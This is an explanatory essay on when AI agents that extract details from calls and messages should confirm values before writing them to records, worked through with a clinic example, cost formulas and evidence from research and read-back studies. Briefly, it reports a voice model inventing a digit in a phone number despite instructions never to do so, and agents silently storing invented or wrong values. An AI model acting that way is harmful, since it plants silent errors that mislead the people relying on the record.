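# When an AI Agent Should Confirm Extracted Information Before Writing It to a Record

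## How an agent turns a conversation into a record

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to operate other software, for example to look up an account, book a slot or change a database entry. Companies and hospitals use agents to listen to calls or read messages, extract names, doses, dates and decisions, and enter them in forms, customer databases and medical records. The agents get some of these details wrong, and a person reading the database can't tell that a phone number is wrong just by looking at it.

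An agent can ask for confirmation before it stores a value, but questions take time, and people who face many of them pay less attention to each (confirmation fatigue). Roughly, a question makes sense when the harm it is likely to prevent outweighs the trouble it causes. Otherwise, it is a needless confirmation.

### A call to a clinic

Suppose Joan Petrie phones her clinic to move an appointment, and an agent answers. The clinic's form has six fields, or slots in a record: name, date of birth, phone number, drug allergy, appointment time and marketing preference. *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) traces this design to GUS, a travel-planning program from 1977. The simplest systems of this type ask questions until every slot is full and then query a database.

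The agent hears the caller or reads a message and turns the words into a value for each field, which is called extraction. It then looks for the existing record that the values belong to. The last step, the write, stores or changes a value in that record. In the call shown in this table, something goes wrong in every field, which is unlikely to happen in a real call.

| Field | What Petrie says | What the agent stores | Kind of error |
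|---|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | "The thirteenth of May, 1962" | 30 May 1962 | Misheard |
| Appointment time | "I can't do Tuesday at ten any more, but Thursday at ten is fine" | Tuesday, 10:00 | Misread |
| Phone number | Nine digits, because she skips one | Ten digits | Invented |
| Marketing preference | Nothing | Yes | Invented |
| Drug allergy | "Penicillin gave me a rash", while talking about an earlier visit | Nothing | Omitted |
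| Name | "Joan Petrie" | The right name, in the record of another Joan Petrie | Attached to the wrong person |

People mishear numbers too. *Improving the Safety of Telephone or Verbal Orders* (Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory, 2006) describes an error report from a health facility in the state in which someone misheard a phone order for 15 mg of the painkiller Toradol as 50 mg. The patient received the drug before the pharmacy had reviewed the order. Voice agents have the same weakness. In *τ-Elicitation*, Ray and Barres (2026) tested agents on calls with simulated users (language models that play the caller). A text version of the agent passed all 200 tasks, while the voice versions often failed, so the failures came from hearing the caller and correcting misunderstandings.

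Misreading happens after the words are received. Another patient in the Advisory's reports told a doctor that she took five 30 mg tablets of phenobarbital at bedtime, and the doctor wrote down 530 mg. Agents that work only with text can also misread. *User confirmation*, by the automation company Workato, gives an example in which a user mentions two ticket numbers in one conversation and the agent updates the wrong ticket.

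Workato calls plausible but wrong values "parameter hallucination", and in some of its examples the agent simply invents the value. In one, a user asks to book leave from Monday without giving an end date, and the agent supplies one. In a forum post, *Unexpected Auto-Correction of Phone Numbers in gpt-realtime-2 Model*, a developer describes an OpenAI voice model altering a caller's phone number. The caller gave nine digits, 638-590-581, and the developer's system, which expected ten, returned a format error. When the caller repeated the same nine digits, the model submitted 638-509-0581, adding a zero in the middle despite instructions never to add or remove digits. This is one developer's report, but it shows how a format check can backfire when the model responds by turning a visibly wrong number into one that looks valid.

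An agent can miss information during extraction, as with Petrie's penicillin, or fail to write it to the record. In *AI Agent Action*, a help page for the messaging platform respond.io, Shing-Yi Tan explains that if the instructions misspell a field's name, the update does not happen and the agent cannot detect this. The agent could extract the allergy correctly, tell Petrie that it had made a note, and leave the field blank.

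Matching can turn a small error into a large one. If the clinic has another Joan Petrie, born on 30 May 1962, the misheard birthday leads the agent to that woman's record. Even details the agent then extracts perfectly do harm, because it writes them to the wrong record. A penicillin allergy, for example, would be added to the other woman's record and remain missing from the patient's own. OpenAI's *Realtime 2.0 Prompting Guide* similarly warns developers that one wrong digit can bring up the wrong account.

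The standard score for extraction does not capture this last kind of error. Jurafsky and Martin define the slot error rate as the number of inserted, deleted or substituted slots divided by the number of slots in the correct answer. If someone asks for an appointment with Chris at 10:30 in a given room and the system gets only the time wrong, the rate is 1/3. The rate is the same no matter whose record receives the values. It also gives a missing allergy the same weight as a wrong marketing preference.

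Every error in the table is a silent error, meaning a wrong or missing value that nothing in the record flags. Automatic checks catch only some errors. Amazon's *Define the Dialog to Collect and Confirm Required Information*, a guide for developers building on the Alexa voice assistant, includes a sample rule that rejects travel dates in the past. A similar rule at the clinic would reject a birthday in the future, but it would miss the error in 30 May 1962 because that date is a plausible birthday.

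### Ways of checking a value

In explicit confirmation, the agent asks directly about a value and waits for the answer before writing it: "I have your date of birth as the thirtieth of May 1962. Is that right?" Implicit confirmation repeats the value while the conversation moves on: "Tuesday at ten, then. Which number can we reach you on?" To object to Tuesday, Petrie has to notice it and ignore the question she has just heard. Jurafsky and Martin describe much the same trade-off, noting that an explicit question lets the user fix a mistake with a simple "no" but is slow and awkward.

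When a user answers "no" to a confirmation, the agent still has to get the right value. People often speak louder, draw out their words or exaggerate their pitch when they correct a machine, and Jurafsky and Martin cite research from the early 2000s in which speech recognisers did worse on corrections than on ordinary sentences. The repair rate, the share of wrong values that end up right after a confirmation, can be well below 100%.

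Read-back means repeating a value to the person who gave it so that they can correct it. Hospitals use it for spoken orders. The nurse writes or types the complete order, reads it aloud, and waits for the prescriber to confirm it. The Advisory recommends saying digits separately, "one six" rather than "sixteen", because listeners often hear "sixty". *Adopt strategies to manage look-alike and/or sound-alike medication name mix-ups*, from the patient-safety organisation ECRI, advises staff to spell the drug name as they read the order back.

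OpenAI's advice for voice agents is close to the hospital routine. The agent should read account numbers back digit by digit, because an error can go unnoticed when the number is read as a whole, and should ask callers to spell email addresses. If the caller corrects one digit, the agent should repeat the whole number before using it. In a phone-agent template in Vonage's *Updating Details*, the agent confirms a new phone number directly before saving it. It says what it understood and asks whether that is correct. If the caller says yes, the number goes to the customer database, and if the caller says no, the step starts again.

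Sign-off, by contrast, happens once the draft record is complete, and it comes from someone responsible for the record, who may not have supplied any of the facts. At the clinic, a receptionist might approve the records of the day's calls at five o'clock. Doctors do the same with notes drafted by AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and write it up.

An agent can also write to the record first, then notify people and let them undo the change. In one mode of Webex, Cisco's call-centre software, the assistant acts without approval and then tells the human call handler what it has done. In the other mode, it fills in a form from the conversation and waits for the handler to review it. Notifying people afterwards avoids the wait, but any wrong value stays in the record until somebody reads the notice and corrects it. If the phone number is wrong, a text message about an appointment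 may already have gone to a stranger by then.

### The speaker and the reviewer

Petrie knows her date of birth, but the receptionist who signs off her record at five o'clock can't check it unless the clinic has the date on file or a recording of the call. Similarly, according to the Advisory, only the prescriber can verify that the listener heard a spoken drug order correctly.

A reviewer is still useful for values that look wrong. The pharmacist questioned the order for 530 mg of phenobarbital because the dose was odd, but had to phone the doctor, who changed it to 150 mg. Nothing about 30 May looks odd, so even a careful reviewer who sees only the finished form has no reason to question it.

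The speaker can also be wrong. A son who calls on his mother's behalf may be unsure which antibiotic gave her a rash, and a caller in a hurry may agree to anything. Once the call ends, the agent can no longer ask the speaker. Gong's *AI Data Extractor* describes sales software that pulls details from customers' calls and emails and can write them to chosen database fields automatically. If a doubt comes up then, the company has to contact the customer again or ask an employee who remembers the call.

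### Confirming a value and authorising an action

An agent can ask the user about a fact ("Is it 15 or 50 milligrams?") or ask for permission to act ("Shall I update the record?"). Amazon's Alexa guide describes a separate setting for each. Developers can have the assistant confirm a single slot ("You said you're leaving from Seattle, right?") or confirm the whole action before saving a trip. Amazon advises them to use both sparingly, because frequent questions annoy people.

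A caller's permission to update a record is not evidence that the new values are correct. If the agent asks Petrie whether it should update her record, she will say yes whether the form has 13 May or 30 May on it, because she called to have the record updated. Including the date in the question helps if she listens to it. Including all six values in one question helps less, because she mostly wants to know about Thursday and a single yes has to cover a birthday, a phone number, an allergy and three other values.

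The reverse holds too. Petrie can confirm her phone number without agreeing to marketing texts.

Software companies often add confirmation for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. In *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function*, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, presents confirmation as a defence against prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text that the agent will read. Asking for consent can help against that threat because Petrie would refuse if a planted instruction told the clinic's agent to cancel her appointments. She would have no such reason to refuse an update she had asked for, even if it contained the wrong birthday.

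### Where products put the check

Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents on Amazon's cloud, lets developers choose which functions need confirmation. AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* uses the example of an assistant for booking leave. The assistant looks up an employee's leave balance without asking, but before booking three days off it shows the details with buttons to confirm or reject. AWS also describes a second method, "return of control", which gives the employee a form where they can edit the number of days and the start date. An employee whose request starts on a Sunday by mistake can correct the date in the form, whereas the first method would only let them reject the request.

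Editing carries its own risk because the agent checks the request for three days against the employee's balance before it shows the form. If the employee then changes the number to 100, the application behind the form has to catch the error. AWS closed this version of the service to new customers on 30 July 2026, according to *Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic maintenance mode*. Its replacement, AgentCore, still lets an agent pause and hand a decision to the developer's own code.

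Workato comes closer to checking values, because its confirmation step lists the values the agent has prepared and the user can correct them before approving. Workato recommends the step for all writes and advises against it for lookups, where it adds work and prevents little. It also keeps the step separate from "business approvals", which go to someone other than the user, such as a manager. The step needs a user in the conversation, so Workato tells customers not to use it in automated runs.

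According to Glean's *Human-in-the-loop confirmations for write actions*, the workplace-search company's web app pauses before a write and shows which application, and where possible which record, the agent is about to change. The user can then allow or cancel the write. After allowing some writes, such as an update to a Salesforce customer record, the user gets a preview with editable fields. Others, including new Google and Microsoft documents, run as soon as the user clicks "allow". An agent's builder can turn off the pause for any step. Scheduled and background agents may perform a small set of writes without a confirmation panel.

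All these products show their panels to whoever is using the software. In the leave example, the same person knows the dates, wants the booking and is at the screen. At the clinic, these roles belong to different people. If a receptionist runs the agent on a recording of Petrie's call, the receptionist answers the box labelled "user confirmation", so the check is a sign-off by the receptionist rather than a confirmation from Petrie.

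Some products limit the damage from extraction errors without asking anyone to confirm the information. The bot in the marketing platform HighLevel has a feature that fills only empty contact fields. This prevents a wrong value from overwriting a correct one, but it would also keep an outdated value when the customer supplies a new one.

Asking for confirmation can also lose data. In *AI Agent: Collect information without confirmation*, a post on respond.io's feature-request board, Wilson Tan asks for a way to switch confirmation off. Tan writes that the agent collected a name, an email address and a phone number, then asked the contact to confirm them. Contacts often stopped replying at that point, and the agent withheld everything it had collected. This is a single report with no figures, and it may not come from a customer, since Tan answers a user's question about the product in Isaac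 Meneses's thread *AI Agent: Collect Information By Context*. The problem is plausible, though. If an agent discards the values it holds when a contact stops replying, it leaves blanks in place of details that were probably right.

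## Theory of when a confirmation is worth its cost

Some contacts stop replying when they are asked a question, and losing them is part of the cost of asking. To compare the total cost with the harm the question prevents, it helps to express both in pounds.

If an agent writes a value without asking, the expected loss is qL, where q is the chance that the value is wrong and L is the loss if it stays wrong. For example, a 5% chance of losing £20 is an expected loss of £1.

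Asking costs c, which covers people's time and the risk that they give up on the conversation. Some of the expected loss remains, because only a share r of wrong values (the repair rate) end up right after a question. A wrong value therefore survives with probability q(1 − r). A question can also do damage, for instance when a caller mishears a correct date and "corrects" it. If h is the chance that asking turns a right value wrong, this adds (1 − q)hL. The full cost of asking is:

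c + q(1 − r)L + (1 − q)hL

Asking beats writing silently when this sum is smaller than qL, which simplifies to:

[qr − (1 − q)h]L > c

The part in brackets is the chance that the question corrects a wrong value minus the chance that it makes a right one wrong. Multiplying this difference by the loss gives the greatest burden at which the question is still worth asking.

### Three fields from the clinic call

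Suppose a question costs the clinic and Petrie a combined £0.30, corrects 35% of wrong values and never makes a correct one wrong (h = 0). These figures and those in the table are invented.

| Field | Chance it is wrong (q) | Loss if it stays wrong (L) | Expected loss without asking (qL) | Loss a question prevents (qrL) | Worth £0.30? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing preference | 0.10 | £1 | £0.10 | £0.035 | No |
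| Phone number | 0.05 | £20 | £1.00 | £0.35 | Just |
| Drug allergy | 0.02 | £2,000 | £40.00 | £14.00 | Yes |

The allergy field is the one most worth confirming, even though the agent is most confident about it. A question about the allergy prevents 40 times as much loss as one about the phone number. Because the agent has stored nothing in the allergy field, it would ask, "I have no drug allergies down for you. Is that right?"

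A simpler design uses one confidence threshold for every field. If the agent asks whenever it is less than 93% sure, it asks Petrie only about the marketing preference. The clinic pays £0.30 to save £0.035, while the phone number and the allergy are recorded unchecked. Raising the threshold to 99% adds a question about the allergy but keeps the useless one about marketing. No threshold makes the agent ask about only the phone number and the allergy, because it is less sure of the marketing preference than of either.

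Under the cost rule, each field has its own threshold. When h is zero, the agent should ask if q is greater than c/(rL), which is 86% for the marketing preference, 4.3% for the phone number and 0.04% for the allergy. The agent should therefore ask about the allergy unless it is at least 99.96% sure of the extracted value.

### Questions that spoil right answers

Raising h from zero to 1% reverses the result for the allergy. The question now corrects a wrong entry in 0.7% of calls and makes a right one wrong in 0.98%. Higher stakes don't change this, because L multiplies both rates. When errors are rare, nearly every question concerns a value that was already right, so even a small h has a large effect.

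The rule is too harsh here because it assigns the same loss to both kinds of mistake. A missed penicillin allergy can kill, while a falsely recorded one might lead a doctor to choose a less suitable antibiotic, at a cost of, say, £50. With that figure, the question prevents £14 of loss and causes £0.49, so it is worth asking.

The agent also doesn't have to accept every correction without checking it. With h at 1%, and assuming every objection to a wrong entry corrects it, only 42% of objections concern an entry that was wrong. Asking a second question, such as "Which drug was it, and what happened?", would be better than overwriting the field immediately.

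### Leaving a field blank

Instead of asking or guessing, the agent can mark a field as unknown. If a nurse has to ask Petrie about allergies at her appointment, the blank might cost £5. That is much less than the £40 expected loss from writing "none", and less than the £26.30 expected loss if the agent asks by phone and the repair rate is 35%. For the marketing preference, a blank costs the clinic almost nothing, so the agent has no reason to ask or guess.

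Leaving a field blank works only if the next reader takes the blank to mean "unknown". In *Unknown is not normal*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) tested programs that calculate clinical risk scores from notes, using 1,200 synthetic emergency cases. A language model marked each finding as present, absent or unknown. When the programs treated unknown findings as normal, they put 8.5% of patients in too low a risk category. When they kept those findings as unknown and asked a simulated clinician about the ones that mattered, the figure fell to 0.1%.

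The program worked out which scores were still possible and asked about a gap only if those scores fell in more than one category. On the HEART score for chest pain, for example, 0 to 3 points means low risk and 4 to 6 means moderate risk. If a patient has 2 points and the notes omit a blood test worth up to 2 more, the total could fall in either category, so the program asks. If the patient has no other points, the test can't change the category, so the program doesn't ask. This policy needed 0.92 questions per case, compared with 1.78 for asking about every gap, and both reached 99.4% accuracy.

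*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) gives the general principle that an answer has no positive value if it would not change the agent's beliefs, its permissions, or the value of what it does next.

The principle is harder to apply to a database than to a risk score. The clinic may use Petrie's phone number for a reminder this week and for an urgent test result next year. The agent can't foresee all the later uses, so L has to include a rough allowance for them.

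### Writing first and fixing later

The same reasoning applies when the agent writes the value first and lets the person undo the change. Let k be the cost of the notice, d the chance that the person catches a wrong value before it does harm, and u the cost of fixing it. The expected cost is k + q[du + (1 − d)L].

Suppose the appointment time has the same q and L as the phone number, and the clinic texts Petrie her booking for £0.05. If she spots 60% of wrong times and correcting one costs £0.50, texting costs about £0.47, compared with £0.95 for asking during the call. Texting doesn't help when the phone number is wrong, because somebody else receives the message.

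### Asking about several fields at once

A summary covers several fields with one interruption. It is worth giving when its repair rate, multiplied by the fields' total expected loss, exceeds its cost. The three fields in the table have a total expected loss of £41.10. If a summary costs £0.50 and repairs 15% of wrong values, it prevents about £6.17 of expected loss, so giving one is much better than saying nothing.

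The summary is still worse than separate questions about the phone number and the allergy, which together cost £0.60 and prevent £14.35 in losses. To do as well, the summary would have to correct 34.7% of wrong values, almost as many as a separate question does, even though Petrie may answer it with a single yes. When errors in one field are very costly, the clinic does better to ask about that field separately.

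### How one question weakens the next

So far every question has had the same repair rate, which ignores confirmation fatigue. Suppose each earlier question in a call cuts the repair rate by a tenth, so that it falls from 35% for the first question to 31.5% for the second and about 28% for the third. The one-tenth reduction is also an invented figure, and only experiments with people can provide a real one.

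If the agent asks about marketing first, the allergy question that follows prevents £12.60 of loss instead of £14.00. The marketing question therefore costs £1.70, which includes this £1.40 reduction and the £0.30 that is visible at the time. Asking for the phone number before asking about the allergy is a mistake for the same reason. The phone question prevents £0.315 of loss if it comes second, after the allergy question, which just covers its cost. If it comes third, it prevents £0.28 and is not worth asking.

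The agent should first ask about the field where a question prevents the most loss, and it should weigh each question's benefit against the attention it takes from later ones. For Petrie, who calls the clinic a few times a year, the drop in attention probably ends with the call. For a receptionist who signs off dozens of records a day, it carries over from one record to the next, so a request that takes little attention on one form can take a lot when it appears on every form.

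### LookOut and its two thresholds

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research applied this kind of reasoning to an email assistant called LookOut. The program looked for a date and time in the user's open Microsoft Outlook message and filled in a draft appointment that the user could edit and save. Before doing so, it used a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages to estimate the probability that the user wanted an appointment.

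Horvitz gave each possible outcome a utility between 0 and 1. The table shows how this works with invented utilities.

| LookOut's choice | User wants an appointment | User doesn't want one |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Create the draft | 1.0 | 0.0 |

If p is the chance that the user wants an appointment, doing nothing has an expected utility of 0.2p + (1 − p), asking has 0.8p + 0.7(1 − p), and creating the draft has p. LookOut picks the highest of the three. Doing nothing is best when p is below 33%, asking is best between 33% and 78%, and creating the draft is best above 78%. These thresholds change with the utilities. An unwanted pop-up does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting. The threshold is lower when the user is in a hurry, because failing to help then does more harm.

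LookOut came with default utilities, but users could enter their own or set the two thresholds directly. When the program couldn't identify a day and time, it opened the calendar at the most likely week instead of guessing. Horvitz recommended "doing less" like this under uncertainty, and an agent applies the same idea when it marks a field as unknown.

The uncertainty in LookOut was about what the user wanted, while the cost rule is about whether a value is right. LookOut left checking the value to the user, who had just read the email and saw the draft before anything went into the calendar, whereas at the clinic Petrie never sees the form.

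With only three options, the best choice moves from doing nothing to asking to acting as the agent's confidence rises. *Proactive Service Agents* extends the calculation to any number of options and warns that they need not follow such an order. An agent writing to a record can also leave a blank, write and notify someone, or pass the matter to a colleague, and the costs determine the order in which these become the best choice.

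### The Value of Information method

LookOut had only one question to consider, but an agent built on a language model can generate many. It has to decide which is best and whether that question is worth asking. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a concept from 1960s decision theory.

The agent starts with beliefs b, a set of probabilities over what might be true. For each action it calculates the average utility under those beliefs, and V(b) is the average for the best action. The agent then imagines asking a question. Each possible answer y has a probability p(y) and would change the beliefs to b<sub>y</sub>. The value of the question is how much better the agent expects to do after hearing the answer:

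VoI = Σ p(y)V(b<sub>y</sub>) − V(b)

The agent subtracts the cost of asking from the value of each question and asks the one with the highest net value. It repeats this until no question is worth its cost, and then acts. For Petrie's phone number, a perfectly reliable answer would be worth £1 because it would remove the whole expected loss. If asking corrects only 35% of wrong values, it is worth £0.35, as in the cost rule.

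In the experiments, a language model (GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash) estimated the beliefs and predicted the answers. There were four kinds of task:

- guessing which of 100 animals a player has in mind, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer
- diagnosing one of 15 conditions through yes-or-no questions, with a reward of 10
- predicting which of three flights a traveller will prefer, given five earlier choices
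- shopping online from a request that lacks details such as size or colour

Dong and colleagues compared the method with four others: never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, telling the model to ask when unsure, and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold.

Two examples show why the stakes matter when an agent decides whether to ask another question. In the animal game, the Value of Information agent stopped after eight questions and correctly guessed an alpaca, although it was only 55% confident. An agent with a 90% confidence threshold continued to question 17 and gave the same answer. In a medical case, the threshold agent reached 90% after nine questions and gave a wrong diagnosis, while the Value of Information agent kept asking questions and gave the correct one.

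The method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Its largest gain, 1.36 utility points, came when Gemini 2.5 Flash played the animal and medical games together. The alternative in each condition was the best one that Dong and colleagues found after trying several settings.

| Cost per question | Best alternative | Its score | Value of Information | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
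| 0.01 | 90% confidence threshold | 8.30 | 8.64 | +0.34 |
| 0.02 | 90% confidence threshold | 6.88 | 7.72 | +0.84 |
| 0.05 | Five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 | +1.36 |
| 0.10 | 50% confidence threshold | 2.28 | 1.38 | −0.90 |
| 0.20 | No questions | 0 | −0.96 | −0.96 |

Dong and colleagues describe the 1.36-point gain as coming from a high-cost setting, but that setting's cost of 0.05 per question is the middle of the five tested. At the two highest costs, the method scored below the best alternative, and at 0.20 it did worse than an agent that never asked. An agent with accurate estimates wouldn't ask questions that cost more than they are worth, so the model probably overestimated how much the answers would help. Comparing the method with the best alternative at each cost is a strict test, though, because a developer wouldn't know in advance which alternative would win. With GPT-4.1 and a cost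 of 0.01 per question, always asking 20 questions in the animal game and 10 in the medical one scored 14.40, slightly more than the method's 14.14.

These tasks reward an agent for finding out something it doesn't know, whereas an agent confirming a phone number already has a value it believes is correct. Dong and colleagues also penalize every question equally, so their results don't account for people getting tired of being asked.

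*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) adds the possibility that the user corrects the agent after it acts. The agent simulates both the answer to a question and the correction that might follow an action, then compares the two. In tests on ambiguous queries with a simulated user, the agent asked fewer questions when the user could correct wrong answers, and the total number of questions and corrections fell, while it rose with every other method.

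The saving depends on somebody noticing the mistake. In that test, the user read each answer and was supposed to object if it missed the point. Nobody checks Petrie's record like that, so an agent that relies on later corrections would write too many values without asking.

### Estimating the chance of error

The worked example took q as given. In practice, software has to estimate it, usually from a confidence score. A score is well calibrated if, for example, 90% of the values with 90% confidence are right. Researchers often measure calibration by the expected calibration error. To calculate it, they group values by confidence, measure the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps. An error of 0.10 means confidence is off by ten percentage points on average.

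In *Beyond Logprobs*, Kumar (2026) had GPT-4o extract fields from real invoices, and 26.6% of the values were wrong. The calibration error was 0.245 for the probabilities the model assigned to its own words and 0.163 for the confidence it stated when asked. Measuring confidence by how often five extractions agreed reduced the error to 0.075. Kumar then trained a classifier on 40 signals, including how legible the invoice was, and adjusted its scores using fields with known answers. This reduced the error to 0.034, although the test set had only 267 fields.

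Kumar also reports that the classifier could accept 80% of the fields with 99.1% accuracy. That can't be right, because only about 73% of all the values were correct. Even with a perfect ranking, accepting 80% of the fields would give at most 92% accuracy.

Confidence scores that work on one kind of document can fail on another. In *VERDICT*, P M, Vignesh and colleagues (2026) trained a program to judge values that Gemini 3 Flash had extracted. On familiar kinds of document, 94.5% of the values with at least 90% confidence were correct, compared with 81.9% on an unfamiliar financial form. On a second unfamiliar form, 97.7% were correct, but only 16% of the fields reached 90% confidence. A clinic that adopts a threshold set on another company's documents could therefore see far more errors than it expects, or far more requests for confirmation.

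A little further training can fix part of the problem. P M and colleagues' program also estimates whether it has found the right place on the page for each value. After training on about 120 labelled fields from the new form, it scored a correct location higher than an incorrect one about 90% of the time, up from 64%. They report this improvement for locations, so it may not carry over to the values.

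Vera Zúñiga's results are much better. On the synthetic notes, the calibration error was 0.014 for the confidence that Claude Haiku 4.5 stated and 0.048 for the word probabilities of a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B. Adjusting the scores on part of the data reduced both errors to 0.002. But another model had written the notes to state each documented value exactly, and they were cleaner than real ones.

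A small change in the threshold greatly changed the number of questions. The program asked the simulated clinician to confirm values that could affect the risk category. With a threshold of 95%, it asked 18 questions over 1,200 cases and caught 9 errors. With a threshold of 99%, it asked 989 and caught 19. The extra 971 questions caught ten more errors and corrected the risk category of about two more patients.

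The extra questions are worth asking if a wrong category is more than about 485 times as harmful as a question, which seems likely for a patient with chest pain. But this clinician always answered correctly. In other runs, Vera Zúñiga used a clinician who gave wrong answers 5% of the time. At that rate, the 961 extra questions about values that were already right would have made about 48 of those values wrong in order to fix ten others.

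The chance of error also depends on the type of field. In Ray and Barres's simulated calls, agents succeeded in all three attempts on 46.7% of phone-number tasks but only 1.7% of medication-name tasks. Kumar found that confidence was well calibrated for numbers but too high for free text. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026) warns against having a model score every field in a single call, because the model may give some fields too little attention.

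Speech recognition can introduce errors before the text reaches the language model. If it turns "thirteenth" into "thirtieth", the transcript contains a clear date, so the extraction model can be highly confident in the wrong value. Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, added noise to recorded sentences and transcribed them with OpenAI's Whisper model. When the noise was at least three times as powerful as the speech, 11.1% of the words and word fragments were wrong even though Whisper gave them at least 70% confidence. When the speech was much more powerful than the noise, the figure was still 5.0%. An estimate of q for a phone call therefore has to include the recogniser's confidence, adjusted for overconfidence.

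Missing information causes a similar problem. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) reports that models answering 500 medical exam questions stayed about as confident when clinical details were missing. Such a model could assign the same confidence to a phone number when the caller has skipped a digit. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) also reports that widely used methods have difficulty staying calibrated as a dialogue goes on, and *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) finds that a user's attempts at persuasion can make calibration worse.

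For the allergy field, no available estimate of the error rate is precise enough to justify skipping the confirmation question. The question stops being worth asking only when the chance of error falls below 0.04%. To be 95% sure that the rate was that low, the clinic would need about 7,000 checked entries without a single mistake. It is simpler to confirm the allergy entry with every caller and put the effort into wording the question so that it rarely turns a correct entry into a wrong one.

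### Who sets the loss and who bears it

A developer could describe the stakes to the language model and let it decide when to ask. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this by offering models one point for a correct answer, nothing for declining to answer, and a penalty of 0.1 to 100 points for a wrong answer. With a penalty of λ, answering makes sense only if the chance of being right is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is 99% for a penalty of 100. The models hardly reacted to the penalty and answered almost every question.

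Results improved when Wang and colleagues applied the formula outside the model, using the models' stated confidence. On a very hard exam with penalties of 10 or more, Gemini 3 Flash's score, scaled to the size of the penalty, rose from −0.517 to −0.169. Declining every question would have scored zero, so the model's confidence was still much too high. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may respond better to penalties.

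Other work suggests that models do act on their confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), stated confidence predicted when each of four models would decline to answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) finds that stated confidence follows the decision to answer more closely than the correctness of the answer. Both findings are compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding if a model uses a fixed confidence threshold and ignores the loss from a mistake. For now, it seems safer to keep the loss for each field in ordinary code and use that code to determine when the agent must ask.

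Someone still has to estimate the loss L for each field, but a rough figure is often enough because the rule depends only on whether L is above or below a break-even point. With the invented numbers, that point is £8.57 for the marketing preference, £17.14 for the phone number and £42.86 for the allergy. Confirming the allergy is therefore worthwhile whether a missed penicillin allergy costs £2,000 or £200,000. The phone number is harder to decide because its £20 loss is a guess, and an equally reasonable guess of £15 would reverse the decision.

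A bigger difficulty is that the person who puts a value on the loss may not be the one who suffers it. If the clinic's manager counts only costs to the clinic, and values a missed allergy at £40 in staff time, the question is no longer worth £0.30. Petrie bears almost all of the harm but has no say in how the clinic configures its agent. The manager also sees longer calls and hang-ups every day, but may never learn of a silent error.

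The formal methods don't solve the problem of errors that harm someone other than the user. Horvitz judged an action by its value to the user, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues assume that the user and the agent share the same goals. That is reasonable when the user is planning a meal or looking for information. But when a son phones a clinic on his mother's behalf, he answers the questions and she takes the antibiotic. If the agent opens the wrong Joan Petrie's record, the woman it harms isn't on the call, so her loss counts only if the clinic has included it in L beforehand.

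## Field evidence from read-back between people and from early telephone systems

The clinic example assumed that a question corrects 35% of wrong values. Long before language models, researchers measured how often people catch an error when they hear a value read back, and how long the read-back takes. They studied hospital laboratories, air traffic control and telephone services for train times.

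### Laboratory results by phone

Laboratories phone urgent results to doctors and nurses, who can mishear them. Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues tested read-back at three health care organisations in *Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information* (2004). Laboratory staff asked the person they called to repeat the message. They found 29 errors in 822 calls (3.5%) this way and corrected them all. Calls to physicians had the highest error rate, with 6 errors in 95 calls.

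The request and the repetition took an average of 12.8 seconds per call, or about six minutes of phone time per corrected error. Under the cost rule, the practice is worthwhile if a misheard result does more harm than taking six minutes of two people's time. Results urgent enough to phone through should easily meet that condition.

The trial can't give a repair rate because it counted only the errors that someone noticed. If a nurse repeated a wrong potassium level and the laboratory didn't notice, the call counted as correct. Finding such misses requires recording the calls and listening to them afterwards.

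### Pilots and controllers

Read-back between people has been studied in recordings of air traffic control, where a controller radios an instruction, the pilot reads it back, and the controller listens for mistakes. Cardosi (1993), in *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications*, had a former controller and three pilots go through 47 hours of tape from eight US centres that handle aircraft between airports. A similar study for the Federal Aviation Administration covered 48 hours from ten airport towers. Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City Air Route Traffic Control*, analysed another ten hours from one centre.

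| Recordings | Instructions | Wrong read-backs | Wrong read-backs the controller missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight centres | 3,576 | 27 (0.76%) | 3 (11%) |
| Ten towers | 8,444 | 19 (0.23%) | 7 (37%) |
| Kansas City centre | 1,169 | 9 (0.77%) | 2 (22%) |

Controllers corrected 43 of the 55 wrong read-backs, or 78%. The counts are small, so the gap between towers and centres could be due to chance. Cardosi also cites a study of approach control in which controllers corrected only half of the errors, which is still well above the 35% assumed for the clinic.

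These figures leave out errors that nobody read back. In the towers, pilots repeated only 28% of messages in full and 37% in part. They answered most of the others with a word such as "roger" or a click of the microphone. A pilot who says "roger" to a misheard instruction gives the controller nothing to check, and the mistake may not show until the aircraft has moved to another radio frequency. In approach control, Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix found that full read-backs rose from 60% in 1996 to more than 82% in 2004.

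### Why wrong read-backs get through

People tend to hear what they expect. In one tower recording, the controller reassigned an aircraft to runway 16 left, and the pilot read back 16 right, apparently the runway the pilot had been expecting. Controllers have the same weakness when they listen to a read-back, because they expect to hear their own instruction. Cardosi adds that their attention may already be on the next message.

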